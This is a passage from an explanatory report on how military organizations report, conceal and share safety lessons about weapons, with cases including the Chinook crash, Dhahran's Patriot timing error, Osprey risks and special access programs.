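The RAF's board of inquiry investigated the FADEC problems, but its report did not dwell on them because the board had no positive evidence of a malfunction on this flight. The civilian crash investigator, A. N. Cable, found that both engines had been running normally at the time of the crash, but told the board that he could not positively verify the helicopter's condition before impact. The board thought the most likely explanation was that the crew had climbed too slowly to clear the hill, but it did not find either pilot negligent.

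Air Vice Marshal Sir John Day and Air Chief Marshal Sir William Wratten then reviewed the report. Under RAF rules, they could find dead aircrew negligent only if there was "absolutely no doubt whatsoever". They nevertheless found that both pilots, Jonathan Tapper and Richard Cook, had been "negligent to a gross degree". After speaking to Day, Philip's panel came to believe he had disregarded Cable's statement and relied on his own judgment of the helicopter's condition. A House of Lords committee later heard from an expert on digital engine controls, whose evidence the two officers did not have.

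When officials first briefed the Defence Secretary, Malcolm Rifkind, they did not tell him that the reviewing officers had disagreed with the board, or how strict the rule was. The public summary also left out the reviewing officers' comments. According to Campaign4Change, a blog that followed the case, Rifkind later said that officials had given him incomplete information and that he had not known about the FADEC's history.

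None of this proves that anyone deliberately hid the software problem. Philip's panel defended the board, whose job was to explain one accident, not to review the whole fleet. The reviewing officers' position is harder to defend. Parliament's Public Accounts Committee did not question their integrity, but it pointed out in 2000 that they were also responsible for keeping the Mark 2 flying. The same blog, Campaign4Change, quotes a draft memo written days after the crash, in which a senior RAF officer complained that the testers' stance contrasted with the efforts of the front line.

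Vigilance's *MOD publishes independent review of Chinook accident* reported that the Defence Council set aside the negligence findings in 2011, as Philip's panel had recommended. The panel found that the evidence left too much doubt to blame the pilots, but it did not find that the software caused the crash. It called the ministry's long defense of the verdict "intransigent".

The argument has continued since then. In Channel 4 News' *Chinook crash*, Sir Liam Fox, the minister who commissioned the review, said on an anniversary of the crash that the ministry may have misled both him and the panel. The website *Chinook Airworthiness Review Team (CHART)* says that an earlier RAF airworthiness report never reached the board or the parliamentary inquiries. Its author says he obtained the report under freedom of information law and gave it to Philip himself. Philip's panel does mention a 1992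 RAF review, which criticized the fleet's manuals, its reliability and the control of modifications to the older Mark 1. Campaigners maintain that the report was also relevant to the Mark 2. These claims concern who knew what and do not identify a cause for the crash.

The manufacturer updated the software, and the Mark 2 received its full release in 1998, but the RAF took longer to change how it investigated accidents. In 1983 an RAF working party had recommended taking accident investigation away from the chain of command, and the RAF had refused. In 1997, partly because of the Chinook controversy, ministers stopped boards from assigning blame for deaths. The separation came in 2008. The officers who rejected the idea in 1983 had the working party's full report, so secrecy does not explain the 25-year delay.

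### The drone at Port Shuaiba

The third case is recent, and the accounts of it still conflict. On March 1, 2026, early in the war with Iran, an Iranian drone hit a command post at Port Shuaiba in Kuwait, killing six American soldiers and wounding more than 30. According to Inquisitr's *Army assigns no blame in Kuwait drone strike that killed 6* (2026), which summarizes reporting by the Associated Press and others, a loudspeaker announced an "all clear" at about 9:38 a.m., and soldiers took off their helmets. The drone came through the roof just before 10. Radar had not detected it, and no alarm had sounded.

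The Army's investigators blamed nobody and recommended no discipline. They wrote that "every effort was made" to prevent casualties and that American bases in Kuwait had layered defenses against missiles and drones. They also found the port's medical evacuation plans adequate, according to Raw Story's *Wounded soldier undercuts report letting Pentagon leaders off the hook for dead* (2026), which draws on the Washington Post. The drone was a jet-powered type that Iran had rarely used against American forces, which may help explain why the sensors missed it.

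Several survivors dispute this, saying that generals knew the port was a likely target and turned down requests for more drone defenses, citing a lack of resources. Five soldiers who were there told the Associated Press (AP) that officers in charge of protection had warned two generals that troops at the port needed air defenses against drones. The AP reported that the generals were carrying out decisions made at higher headquarters. The only American air defense at the port was a Patriot battery, which is poorly suited to shooting down drones. One of the five, Major Stephen Ramsbottom, complained to Congress in November and asked for an independent investigation, because in his view the military investigating itself "just isn't really working."

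The public cannot yet settle the dispute. Many of the nearly 400 pages in the Army's report are heavily redacted, and more than 50 are completely blank. According to the Post, the Army will not explain publicly how the drone got past the defenses. The Pentagon said it had released little for nine months because it wanted to brief the families first. The survivors mainly object to decisions made before the attack. The investigators considered and rejected those objections; disagreement over the decisions is not evidence that anyone hid a failure.

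### How concealment shows

A false report is easiest to catch when someone else keeps a record of the same events. If a squadron lists an aircraft as ready but never flies it, for example, the readiness report won't match the flight log. Automated weapons could make this check easier, since many record their own tracks and changes of mode. An auditor could compare the machine's log with the crew's report if the crew can't alter the log and the auditor is cleared to read it.

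Scores that are too good are another warning sign. Wong and Gerras found that compliance slides almost always showed nearly 100 percent, even though the units could not have done all the work. A new and complicated weapon with no reported faults probably deserves an inspection. So does a sudden improvement just before a funding decision, though it proves nothing by itself, because new aircraft do become more reliable as crews get used to them. According to the inspector general's dates, the Osprey's jump from 57 to 73 percent was not part of the fraud.

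Hidden findings also tend to come out through someone who is not supposed to publish them, such as the mechanic at New River, or who has no official role, such as the campaigner with his freedom of information request. Looking for such sources misses every case that stayed hidden and also produces false alarms. The press obtained the Port Shuaiba findings before the Army released them, and a survivor went to Congress, but both could happen after an honest inquiry.

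Classification did little to help the Osprey squadron hide its false maintenance records. Generals quoted readiness rates to reporters, and enough people could see the records that one of them wrote a letter. CBS News reported that McCorkle had discussed maintenance information that should be "close-held", but an officer can ask for discretion without classifying anything. In a special access program, fewer people would have seen the false entries, and a mechanic who wrote to a television program would have risked prosecution.

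In the Chinook case, officials could have briefed the minister, Rifkind, on the disagreement and the FADEC without any clearance problem, but they didn't. Secrecy probably did more to hold back the families, who spent years arguing over documents they had not seen. It was not their only obstacle, though. The verdict against the pilots stood until 2011, even though parliamentary committees had discussed the software problems in public in 1998 and 2000.

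The Port Shuaiba redactions might hide a weakness that Iran could exploit again, or they might cover details that support the survivors. Nobody without a clearance can tell which. An independent investigator could read the redacted pages without publishing them, so Congress could grant Ramsbottom's request without showing Iran how its drone got through.

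## Passing a lesson to other units

An honest report that reaches headquarters unaltered must still get to the other people who face the same hazard. They may fly the same aircraft from another base or run the same software on another continent, and they have no reason to search for a fault they have never seen. The American military has a standing program for sharing lessons with them, and Congress's auditors have examined parts of this work several times since 1995.

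### The Joint Lessons Learned Program

Each US service collects its own lessons, and the Joint Staff runs a further program for lessons that matter to more than one service. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Lessons Learned Program* lists five phases. In discovery, somebody writes down an observation from an exercise or operation. In validation, staff check that the observation is sound and matters beyond one unit. In resolution, an office works out a remedy, such as new training, a change of doctrine or an equipment repair. Evaluation tests whether the remedy fixes the problem. In dissemination, staff send the lesson to whoever could use it.

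If units followed that order strictly, a battery would hear about a software fault only after somebody had fixed it and tested the fix. The Air Force's hazard rules avoid this by putting the warning before the repair.

The program's database is the Joint Lessons Learned Information System (JLLIS). Users need a Common Access Card, the identity card the Pentagon issues to service members, civilian employees and some contractors. They can enter observations and search other people's, and a lessons manager at the command reviews new entries.

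The Pentagon keeps separate copies of JLLIS on its unclassified and Secret networks. A Secret entry stays on the Secret copy unless someone declassifies it or writes a version without the sensitive parts. A mechanic who searches the unclassified copy cannot see that the Secret entry exists. Even if she has the clearance to read it, she may miss it because she works at an unclassified terminal. Findings from special access programs belong on neither network.

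The office that owns a lesson, called its "office of primary responsibility", has to find the remedy. Ownership is easy to settle if the remedy is an extra class at a training school, but harder for an aircraft that three services fly, a joint office manages and a contractor builds. If nobody owns the lesson, people can still read the entry, but no one has to pay for a repair or answer for the delay.

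### The 1995 audit

The broadest check on this system, *Military Training* (1995), predates JLLIS. It is a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), then named the General Accounting Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. From December 1993 to December 1994, GAO staff read the services' rules and individual lessons reports, and interviewed program managers, training-center officials and leaders of units that had been through large exercises. They concluded that units were repeating many of the same mistakes, including some that could lead to friendly fire.

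Air Force staff had reached a similar conclusion. After the American operation in Somalia, they wrote that almost every problem there was already in the joint lessons database from earlier exercises and operations. The services had trouble passing each other the orders that told aircraft where to fly in the 1991 Gulf War, and had the same trouble in Haiti in 1994, although the Air Force had recorded the problem. Navy records showed crews misusing friendly identification codes at least as far back as 1989.

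Many lessons never got into a database. Marine Corps officials estimated that they received less than half of the required reports on major exercises. One Air Force command collected only five lessons in 1991. A wing under that command found that radars were identifying friendly aircraft as hostile. Other aircraft then treated the friendly aircraft as threats, which disrupted a strike mission. The wing kept this lesson in its own files because it did not know its command had a lessons program.

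Other lessons were recorded but seldom read. One major Air Force command held more than 4,000 lessons but received about one request a week from its units in 1994. Marines told GAO that they knew of nobody in their unit who had used the database, because no one had trained them on it. Navy staff said they were too busy. The Navy also left out any lesson that resembled an earlier entry, so users could not tell from the database whether a fault had occurred once or ten times.

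The Air Force's main fighter training center, at Nellis in Nevada, had recorded why its pilots kept "shooting" their own side in training. Controllers in radar planes and escort pilots did not know about all the friendly aircraft on a mission, and pilots set the wrong modes or codes in their identification equipment. Other major commands could not search the center's database. In April 1994, during GAO's review, two American F-15 pilots flying from a base in Turkey shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, killing 26 people. The helicopters were using the wrong identification code for that airspace, and the controllers in the radar plane did not warn the fighters about them. These errors closely resembled the ones recorded at Nellis, but there is no evidence that reading those records would have changed what anyone did that day.

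The Army did better on friendly fire. Its analysts looked for trends in incidents at its main training center from 1990 to 1993 and wrote a plan to correct them, and the incidents then fell by more than half. GAO had no comparison group, so other changes may have contributed. But the Army was the only service that routinely analyzed its lessons for trends, and this is the only case in the audit where the number of failures fell.

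GAO now lists all eight of its 1995 recommendations as implemented, but its notes on them give no figure for whether units went on to repeat fewer mistakes. The notes describe new rules and working groups. According to the notes, the Pentagon had replied that the Joint Staff lacked the resources to analyze trends, and the Navy was considering using reservists because it was short of money for analysts.

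The main causes GAO gave were poor training, busy units, scattered databases and weak follow-up, not classification. But most of the lessons it described were about planning and coordination, and staff may have kept the more sensitive findings about weapons elsewhere.

### Missing labels and phone calls

By 2015 the services shared JLLIS, but GAO's *Operational Contract Support* (2015) found that lessons about one subject, the use of contractors in military operations, were hard to search for because the system had no label or agreed place for them. Several organizations were working on the subject separately, and none was responsible for bringing the lessons together. Apart from the Army, the services generally weren't collecting them.

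The Pentagon has since acted on all five recommendations. It set up a shared area for contracting lessons in late 2015, later adopted a standard title format so that searches would find them, and made one Joint Staff directorate responsible for integrating them. It took an audit to bring about these changes, and they covered only contracting. Somebody searching for every case in which a computer mislabeled an aircraft would still have trouble finding them all unless the people who wrote the entries had used the same words.

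The F-35 fighter is a closer match for automated weapons, since it depends heavily on software and three services fly it. For *Warfighter Support* (2018), GAO auditors compared how the Marine Corps distributed its reports on F-35 exercises with the joint program's guidance, and interviewed officials from the services and the program office. The Marines posted their lessons on their own website but relied on personal relationships and phone calls to tell the Air Force or the Navy. A call can be quicker and franker than a database entry, but it reaches only people the caller knows, and the arrangement ends when either person changes jobs.

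GAO first delivered this work in a classified report because the Pentagon judged some of the material on the aircraft's capabilities and the Marines' preparedness to be secret. The part about sharing lessons was unclassified, as was the recommendation to share F-35 lessons formally across the services.

The Pentagon agreed with the recommendation, but GAO still lists it as open. Officials said in December 2019 that a lessons database would be ready in the third quarter of 2020. In May 2021 they reported considerable progress but gave GAO no further details. By the summer of 2022, program officials were describing an internal dispute over which part of the Pentagon should have authority over the matter. The department says the services can already get into one another's systems but few people know how, so an F-35 pilot with permission to read a lesson and a network connection to it may never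 see it.

### The Osprey, thirty years after the first audit

The Marine Corps, Air Force and Navy all fly the V-22 Osprey, which has had four fatal accidents since 2022 that killed 20 service members. In *Osprey Aircraft* (2025), GAO found that the services had not settled who must ensure known safety risks are dealt with, or how to share safety information routinely.

Osprey crews from the three services had not been meeting regularly to compare their knowledge of the aircraft or their emergency procedures. A Marine officer told GAO that people had to rely on "underground" information, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy and GAO Reports Fault Material Issues, Poor Coordination Between Services* (2025). Military Times' *GAO* (2025) reports that the program had closed 45 risk assessments, the formal files that track each known hazard, and left 34 open. Eight of the open ones concerned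 serious and potentially catastrophic risks, and half of those eight had been open for ten years or more.

The Navy command that manages the Osprey published its own review on the same day in December 2025. The Cipher Brief's *New Reports Reveal Years of Unaddressed Osprey Safety Risks* reports that seven of the 12 most serious accidents in four years involved part failures that the program had already identified as major problems but not addressed. A manufacturing flaw in gearbox parts dated from 2006, but the program office did not formally assess the risk until March 2024, four months after cracked gear metal contributed to a crash off Japan that killed eight airmen.

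Better sharing would not have repaired the gearbox, because the office responsible for the repair already knew about the flaw. This part of the record supports the view that money and procurement decide what gets fixed. Sharing might have helped crews manage the hazard in the meantime, for example by showing them how another service handled a gearbox warning. Secrecy does not explain either failure well, because the aircraft's hazards had been in public accident reports for years. The Osprey evidence is limited, though, because most of these faults are mechanical, and a worn gear is easier to describe in an unclassified notice than a weakness in a weapon's software.

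NAVAIR (2025), the Navy command responsible for the review, says that the services are carrying out its 32 recommendations and that the Osprey is airworthy under current restrictions. Nieberg (2026) reports in *Marine Corps says Ospreys are getting a safety-focused overhaul* that the Marine Corps is replacing gearbox parts with ones made of harder steel. However, GAO had still not seen a systematic way of addressing risks. In testimony summarizing its review, GAO added that the program had taken steps to correct faulty maintenance data on parts common to all three services, but that the completion of those steps had not been confirmed.

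### Dhahran, 1991

Lessons can also reach other units too slowly or too vaguely, as happened with the Patriot timing error behind the 28 deaths at Dhahran. On February 25, 1991, a nearby battery was on duty but did not fire at the Scud that struck there. *Patriot Missile Defense*, a 1992 GAO report, explains the failure.

The battery's computer measured time by counting tenths of a second since it was last started. To get seconds, the software multiplied the count by one tenth. One tenth has no exact form in binary, just as one third has none in decimal, and the computer kept only 24 binary digits of it. The stored value was too small by about 0.000000095. That hardly matters over a few minutes, but 100 hours contain 3.6 million tenths of a second:

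3,600,000 × 0.000000095 ≈ 0.34 seconds

The Patriot needed an accurate time to confirm a target. After the radar detected something, the computer used the object's speed and the time of the detection to predict where a real missile would appear next. The radar then searched a narrow window around that point, called the range gate. If it found nothing there, the computer dropped the target as a false detection. A Scud travels hundreds of meters in a third of a second, so a timing error of that size moved the window completely off the missile.

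| Hours since the last restart | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of the window (meters) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 |
| 72 | 0.2472 | 494 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

GAO reported that after eight hours the window had shifted by 20 percent of its length, which implies a window about 275 meters long. After 20 hours the center was off by half that length, and the missile would be at the edge. The battery at Dhahran had been running for more than 100 hours.

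An error that affects every time reading equally should mostly cancel when the computer subtracts one reading from another. The mathematician Robert Skeel explained in *SIAM News* in 1992 that it didn't cancel because programmers had earlier written a more accurate conversion but inserted it in only some of the about half a dozen places where the software needed it. The computer was therefore subtracting a less accurate time from a more accurate one.

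The warning came from Israel, which also operated Patriots. American commanders in Saudi Arabia had chosen not to attach data recorders to their batteries because they feared the recorders would cause an unexpected shutdown, so the Army depended on Israeli recordings. On February 11 the Patriot project office received Israeli data showing the 20 percent shift after eight hours. Army officials confirmed the loss of accuracy but assumed that other users did not run their batteries that long. Programmers had corrected the software by February 16.

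On February 21 the project office told Patriot users that "very long run times" could shift the range gate and that new software was on its way. The office did not specify how many hours counted as very long. Officials told GAO they had not thought more detail was necessary, based on the same assumption about how crews ran their batteries. The Dhahran battery had been running for 100 hours without interruption when the attack came, so it must have started that run at about the time the office sent this message.

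The new software reached Dhahran on February 26, the day after the attack. Officials attributed the delay to arranging air and ground transport in wartime. Even without the software, an instruction to restart the system every eight hours would have kept the crew safe that night, since a restart takes a minute or two and sets the clock back to zero.

Classification was not the obstacle. Israel had shared the data, and the project office had a channel to the crews and used it. The engineers knew how the error grew with time and the crews knew how long their systems had been running, but neither group asked the other. Iraq might have learned something useful from a leaked instruction to restart, but GAO did not find that the project office kept the message vague for that reason.

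### Guam, 2008

The B-2 bomber is one of the most secret aircraft the United States flies, so its first crash is a better test of whether classification keeps a lesson from reaching other units. On February 23, 2008, a B-2 that had cost about $1.4 billion stalled just after takeoff from Guam and crashed. Both pilots ejected.

The Air Force's accident investigation board, under Major General Floyd Carpenter, traced the crash to water in the sensors that measure air pressure around the aircraft. The flight computers use these readings to calculate airspeed and the angle at which the wing meets the air. Before the flight, maintenance staff had calibrated the sensors while three of the 24 were damp, so the calibration added a correction for their false readings. When the crew switched on the sensor heaters, as they normally would before takeoff, the water evaporated but the correction remained.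 The computers then calculated too high an airspeed and a negative wing angle, and they pitched the nose up to about 30 degrees. The aircraft was flying too slowly to recover.

Some people in the B-2 force already knew how to prevent this. During a deployment to Guam in 2006, crews and maintainers noticed that the sensors needed unusually large corrections in the humid air, and learned to run the heaters before calibrating. Some kept doing so. But nobody put the step into the technical manual or a formal lessons report, and the people who calibrated the aircraft in 2008 did not use it. The board listed this poor communication as a contributing factor.

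The missing instruction was to turn on a heater, which would not help an enemy find a stealth bomber. It had to pass between people in the same small force, with the same clearances, who maintained about 20 aircraft. Secrecy may have contributed indirectly by giving engineers from other programs, who might have recognized a moisture problem, less chance to see the data, but the board's account does not depend on this. In a group this small, people may also assume that everyone has already heard.

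### Alaska, 2025

The crash of an F-35 at Eielson Air Force Base in Alaska on January 28, 2025, involved a lesson that had been written down. The Air Force's investigation board, under Colonel Michael Lewis, reported that August that water had contaminated the hydraulic fluid in the landing gear and frozen in temperatures around minus 18 degrees Celsius. After takeoff the nose gear would not retract properly, and when the pilot lowered it again the wheel locked at an angle to the left.

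The pilot circled for about 50 minutes while he talked by conference call with five engineers from Lockheed Martin, the manufacturer. They had him touch the runway and take off again, twice, to try to knock the wheel straight. By the second attempt, ice had also stopped the struts of the main landing gear from extending fully. As a result, the sensors that detect whether the aircraft's weight is on its wheels indicated that the jet was on the ground. Although it was still in the air, the computer switched to the control rules it uses for taxiing. The pilot could no longer control the jet and ejected safely. The loss was $196.5 million.

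Lockheed Martin had warned nine months earlier, in a maintenance newsletter of April 2024, that the sensors could give false readings in extreme cold and that the pilot might then have difficulty controlling the aircraft. The board concluded that the engineers on the call would probably have advised a full-stop landing or a controlled ejection, instead of a second touch-and-go, if they had consulted the newsletter. The board also blamed poor control of the hydraulic fluid at the base and the decisions made during the call.

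The engineers worked for the company that had issued the warning, so no security marking or company boundary kept it from them. But they were trying to straighten a nose wheel, and the warning was about sensors on a different part of the landing gear. People can have a document and still not connect it with the problem they are working on, particularly while a jet overhead is burning fuel. A search tool that matched the cold, the frozen gear and the sensors might have found the newsletter in time, but someone would first have had to think of searching for a hazard that had not yet appeared.

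Nine days later, ice formed in the landing gear of another F-35 from the same base. That one landed safely.

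## Passing a lesson between secret programs

The maintainers who learned about damp B-2 sensors in 2006 could have told anyone in the bomber force, because everyone who needed the lesson held the same clearances. But two engineers in different special access programs (SAPs) often can't discuss their work with each other. They may use the same component from the same company, while neither is allowed to know that the other's program exists. A lesson then usually passes between the programs only if someone with access to both notices that they share a problem.

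### Acknowledged, unacknowledged and waived

The Department of Defense's *Management, Administration, and Oversight of DoD Special Access Programs* (2024) defines acknowledged and unacknowledged programs. The Pentagon admits that an acknowledged program exists but keeps its technology secret, while it keeps even the existence of an unacknowledged program secret. The Air Force began flying the F-117 stealth attack aircraft in 1981 but did not tell the public about it until 1988.

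A waived program is an unacknowledged one that the Secretary of Defense has excused from the normal reports to Congress. The U.S. Code still requires the Secretary to give the withheld information, and the reason for withholding it, to the chairman and ranking minority member of each defense committee. The only other committee staff who may normally have access are the staff directors and one security manager from each committee.

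Broad "umbrella" programs contain compartments, which may contain sub-compartments. A person admitted at one level normally has access to everything below it. Since 2024 the Pentagon has separated "Joint Force Integration" programs, which it intends to share fairly widely among the services, from "Strategic Enabler" programs, which it shares much less.

### Getting onto the list

A candidate can join a secret program only if someone already in it nominates her and explains why she needs the information and what she would contribute. She must hold the right clearance, sign a further nondisclosure agreement and accept that she may have to take a polygraph test. A designated official then approves or refuses her.

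For a Joint Force Integration program, that official should consider whether she could help separate but related programs work together, but the rules forbid considering this for a Strategic Enabler program. The Department of Defense's *Special Access Program Policy* (2024) contains the same tension. Officials must limit access to the minimum number of people necessary, but they may let a person see similar information elsewhere to encourage collaboration.

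Some offices also cap the number of places in a program, called billets, and security and computer staff count toward the cap. When a program is full, an outside engineer may have to wait for somebody to leave. Even after she is admitted, she can read the files only in an accredited room or on an approved network, so nobody can send them to her ordinary Secret account.

A few people can see across programs. Each year the Deputy Secretary of Defense approves a list of positions that carry access to every special access program (SAP) in the department. Others receive a "portfolio" covering many programs. The directors of the services' special access offices also sit on a working group that compares how programs protect similar technology and shares good practice. However, their job is to manage secrecy, and they may not recognize a software fault.

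### One engineer's warning

Suppose an engineer on a secret drone program finds that the drone's navigation unit gives a false heading after several hours in extreme cold. The supplier sells the same unit to a secret missile program in another service. She tells her program manager and security officer, who may never have heard of the missile.

The supplier is the most obvious link between the two programs because it shipped both units. But under the Department of Defense's *Special Access Program Security Manual* (2025), contractors may enter only the programs listed in a classified addendum to their contract. An employee who hears about the drone's fault may not know where the other unit went, and a colleague who knows may not be cleared for the drone program.

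The warning could go up to the service's special access office, and from there to the Pentagon's central one. Officials keep a single database of who has access and which facilities are approved, but it doesn't show which programs bought a particular navigation unit. Somebody cleared for both programs would have to look for that connection. In most cases the warning probably stops here without anyone deciding to stop it.

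An official who does spot the match needs permission to pass on the details. The manual has rules for moving technology between SAPs, which would probably cover a full technical account of the fault. If the programs have the same category and classification level, the two program managers can approve a transfer themselves, but they must coordinate with the receiving program's security officer. They must also check for intellectual-property restrictions and confirm that the receiving program's classification guide, its list of what to keep secret, protects the material, updating the guide first if it does not. If the drone is unacknowledged and the missile is acknowledged, the decision goes up to the service's special access office. None of the manual's 15 sections is about safety hazards, so it is unclear how officials would treat an urgent warning.

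An official could tell the missile program to recalibrate its navigation unit after six hours in the cold, without mentioning the drone. At Dhahran, an unexplained instruction to restart the Patriot every eight hours would have been enough. But the missile engineers would have to take the advice on trust, and could not ask about conditions the drone never met. If the fault is in a chip, the supplier could send customers an ordinary unclassified notice, though that is harder when the fault appears only at a secret altitude or speed.

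Programs also lose knowledge over time. An engineer assigned elsewhere for more than 180 days normally loses her access. Contractors may not keep special access program information after a contract closes unless the government agrees in writing. When the Pentagon shuts a program, it can archive the files under their old restrictions, and only a few special access offices keep access. Those offices may let others see the files to help with current work, but someone has to know that the archive holds something useful.

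### The Mark 6 exploder

The US Navy's Mark 6 torpedo exploder, an early automated weapon, shows what can happen when a secret device fails and the people using it know little about it. The exploder was meant to detect how a steel ship distorts the Earth's magnetic field and set off the warhead as the torpedo passed beneath the keel, where the blast could break the ship's back. A second mechanism was supposed to fire if the torpedo struck the ship directly.

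The Navy developed the device in secret in the 1920s at Newport, Rhode Island, and tested it twice with live warheads, both times against an old submarine, L-8. According to the Naval Submarine League's *A New Perspective*, one torpedo ran under the target and left only a trail of bubbles, and the other sank it. One success in two attempts is consistent with a true success rate from about 1 to 99 percent. The Navy later offered its Bureau of Ordnance, which was responsible for torpedoes, an old destroyer as a target but would not allow a live warhead, and the bureau declined the offer.

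Secrecy also kept the Mark 6 exploder from the submarine crews. In peacetime they trained with a simpler exploder that worked only on contact, and the manual for the Mark 6 stayed in a safe. When the war began, few captains had any experience with the Mark 6.

The torpedoes soon began exploding early or hitting ships without exploding. The U.S. Naval Institute explains that the size of the magnetic change a ship caused depended on its latitude. The Earth's field points steeply downward at Newport but is almost horizontal near the equator, so a ship there disturbs it differently. The Navy had taken magnetic readings near the equator before the war, but had not fired live torpedoes there.

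According to the Naval Submarine League, the early failures were typically blamed on the captains. The bureau had some reason to doubt their reports, since inexperienced captains do miss. But it was judging reports about a device it had built and almost nobody else understood. Some captains lost patience and disconnected the magnetic feature, so their later reports were a poorer guide to how the weapon worked as designed.

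Other faults made the diagnosis harder. In June 1942 Charles Lockwood, then commanding submarines in western Australia, had torpedoes fired through a fishing net and found that they ran about ten feet deeper than set. The bureau accepted this within a couple of months. Torpedoes that ran at the right depth still exploded early, so on June 24, 1943, Admiral Chester Nimitz, commander of the Pacific Fleet, ordered his submarines to deactivate the magnetic feature.

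The premature explosions stopped, but many torpedoes still failed to explode when they hit. In July the submarine *Tinosa* fired one torpedo after another into a stationary Japanese tanker from an almost perfect position, and they failed to explode. Its captain kept his last torpedo for experts to examine.

That attack led Lockwood, by now commander of the Pacific Fleet's submarines, to run decisive tests in August and September 1943. His crews fired live torpedoes at an underwater cliff in Hawaii and recovered one that had not exploded. They also dropped warheads fitted with the exploder from a crane onto a steel plate. The firing pin often jammed after a square hit but usually worked after a glancing one. Workshops at Pearl Harbor made a lighter pin, which largely solved the problem 21 months after the United States entered the war.

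The Bureau of Ordnance's official history of the war acknowledged that measures meant to hide the exploder from the enemy had also hidden its defects from the people who imposed the secrecy. But the bureau could have fired a test torpedo at a cliff despite the secrecy. It did not because a torpedo cost around $10,000, money was short between the wars, and the bureau trusted its own design. Knowing more about the exploder did not make people quicker to doubt it either. Rear Admiral Ralph Christie, who had helped to develop it, replaced Lockwood in western Australia, outside Nimitz's authority, and kept using the magnetic feature for months after Nimitz had banned it.

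The proximity fuze, another secret device sponsored by the Bureau of Ordnance, is a useful comparison. It was a tiny radio set in an anti-aircraft shell that detonated the shell near its target. According to NAVSEA, the Navy's ship-systems command, even using the words "variable" or "proximity" together with "fuze" was classified. The Navy did not fully declassify the program until 1954. Many hundreds of people worked on the fuze, repeatedly firing and redesigning it, and it went from a new idea in August 1940 to a production contract by early 1942.

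The Naval Submarine League notes that the bureau required a 50 percent success rate before putting the fuze into production. The Mark 6 had technically achieved the same rate with its two shots. Both projects were kept strictly secret, so secrecy can't explain the difference in testing. A shell is much cheaper than a torpedo, and the fuze's developers had wartime budgets. The Mark 6 had neither advantage, and because of secrecy, few people outside the bureau could complain before the war.

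### The A-12

The A-12, a stealth attack aircraft for the Navy's carriers, never flew, so its failure was one of engineering and cost, not automation. It is relevant because the Air Force was already flying one stealth aircraft, the F-117, and building another, the B-2, while the Navy's contractors struggled to design theirs.

According to The Black Vault, an archive of government documents, the A-12 was a special access program from the beginning. In January 1988 the Navy hired McDonnell Douglas and General Dynamics to develop it. The Los Angeles Times (1990) reported that the companies would pay any costs above the contract's ceiling price of $4.78 billion.

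Neither company had built the F-117, which was Lockheed's, or the B-2, which Northrop was building. Northrop was also on the rival team for the A-12, but that team dropped out without submitting a final bid. This left the Navy with only the team that had less stealth experience.

It is unclear how much help that team got from the Air Force's programs. After the Navy canceled the contract, the companies argued in court that the government knew how to design and manufacture stealth aircraft and had failed to share what it knew. The government disputed this, and the companies had a strong financial reason to argue it because the Navy wanted more than $1 billion back. The courts could not settle the question because the evidence was secret. In *General Dynamics Corp. v. United States* (2011), the Supreme Court held that neither side could recover money from the other when state secrets prevented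 a court from examining a plausible defense of this kind. The companies and the Navy settled in 2014. The claim that compartmentalization deprived the A-12 of stealth knowledge remains plausible but unproven.

The evidence about oversight inside the Pentagon is better. The defense website 19FortyFive lists excessive secrecy among the causes of the failure. Secrecy kept away officials who might have examined the program, its managers abandoned the standard reports, and people passed on information by word of mouth. Auditors can't compare conversations the way they compare written reports.

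Air & Space Forces Magazine's *How the A-12 Went Down* also blames managers and contractors. The Navy's program manager kept describing the aircraft as on track after a Pentagon analyst had detected a possible cost overrun. Other officials knew of problems but were reluctant to challenge their superiors, and a report on the difficulties was filed and forgotten. A Navy inquiry led by deputy general counsel Chester Paul Beach found that the contractors had noticed rising costs and delays but had not told the Navy promptly.

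These people had access to the A-12 program. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the inquiry found that the contractors' cost data clearly showed significant problems, and an oversight review projected that the contract would probably exceed its ceiling by $1 billion. Defense Secretary Dick Cheney presented his aircraft plans to Congress in 1990 without an accurate account of the A-12. The contractors then revealed a $2 billion overrun and a delay of more than a year. A Los Angeles Times editorial (1990) accused Cheney's subordinates of deliberately deceiving him.

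The Navy inquiry blamed an "abiding cultural problem" and predicted that similar failures would recur unless somebody solved it. In January 1991 the Navy terminated the contract. The official reason, reproduced by the DoD Inspector General, was that the contractors could not build an aircraft that met the requirements on schedule. By then the government had spent almost $2.7 billion on the development contract (GAO, 1991).

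This record supports blaming management more than secrecy for the overrun. Some cleared officials could see the overrun, and wider access would not have made them speak up. But it would have brought in more people with no stake in the program, and one of them might have pressed the issue. Management is harder to blame for the missing stealth knowledge. If the Air Force did withhold data that the A-12's designers needed, candor within the Navy could not have supplied it.

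### Do the channels between programs work?

Defenders of special access argue that some officials are cleared across programs, that contractors carry experience from one project to the next, and that small secret teams can work quickly because fewer people have to approve each decision.

The F-117 is evidence that a small cleared team can learn from its own failures without outside scrutiny. Lockheed first built two smaller stealth prototypes, called Have Blue, and lost both in crashes. It used what it learned to build the F-117, which first flew in 1981, less than three years after the Air Force ordered it.

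Lockheed also saved time by taking engines from the Navy's F/A-18 fighter and flight-control parts from the Air Force's F-16. Such borrowing is easy because engineers in a secret program can usually read about less secret ones. Passing information the other way is much harder. If the F-117 team had found a fault in an F-16 part, it would have needed a way to warn F-16 units without revealing where the part had failed.

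A company can also apply its experience only to the programs it wins. Northrop's work on the B-2 did not help the A-12, because Northrop was on the team that lost the contract. The Pentagon's SAP Corporate Portfolio Program is meant to make better use of company knowledge by helping defense firms respond more cooperatively across projects. A company portfolio could let one engineer compare faults on several aircraft, but the security manual still limits each contractor to the programs or portfolios listed on its contract. Companies also need written permission to use SAP information in their own research.

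Officials with access across programs have sometimes detected trouble, as the A-12's cost analyst did. Auditors can also get access. In 1999 the DoD Inspector General examined two Air Force programs, Big Safari and Senior Year, after a hotline complaint about their use of special access procedures. The draft report contained no findings or recommendations. GAO staff can get access for particular projects, usually after the Pentagon consults the leaders of the defense committees. These examples show that outsiders can inspect a secret program when asked, but that is different from noticing that two programs have bought the same faulty part.

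There is no clear public example of a safety warning that passed from one special access program to another and prevented an accident. That is only weak evidence that the channels for sharing warnings don't work, since such successes rarely become public. The Pentagon could test the channels privately by picking a known fault in one program and tracing how many others used the same component, when each heard about the fault, and whether they checked for it.

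### Reforms since 2023

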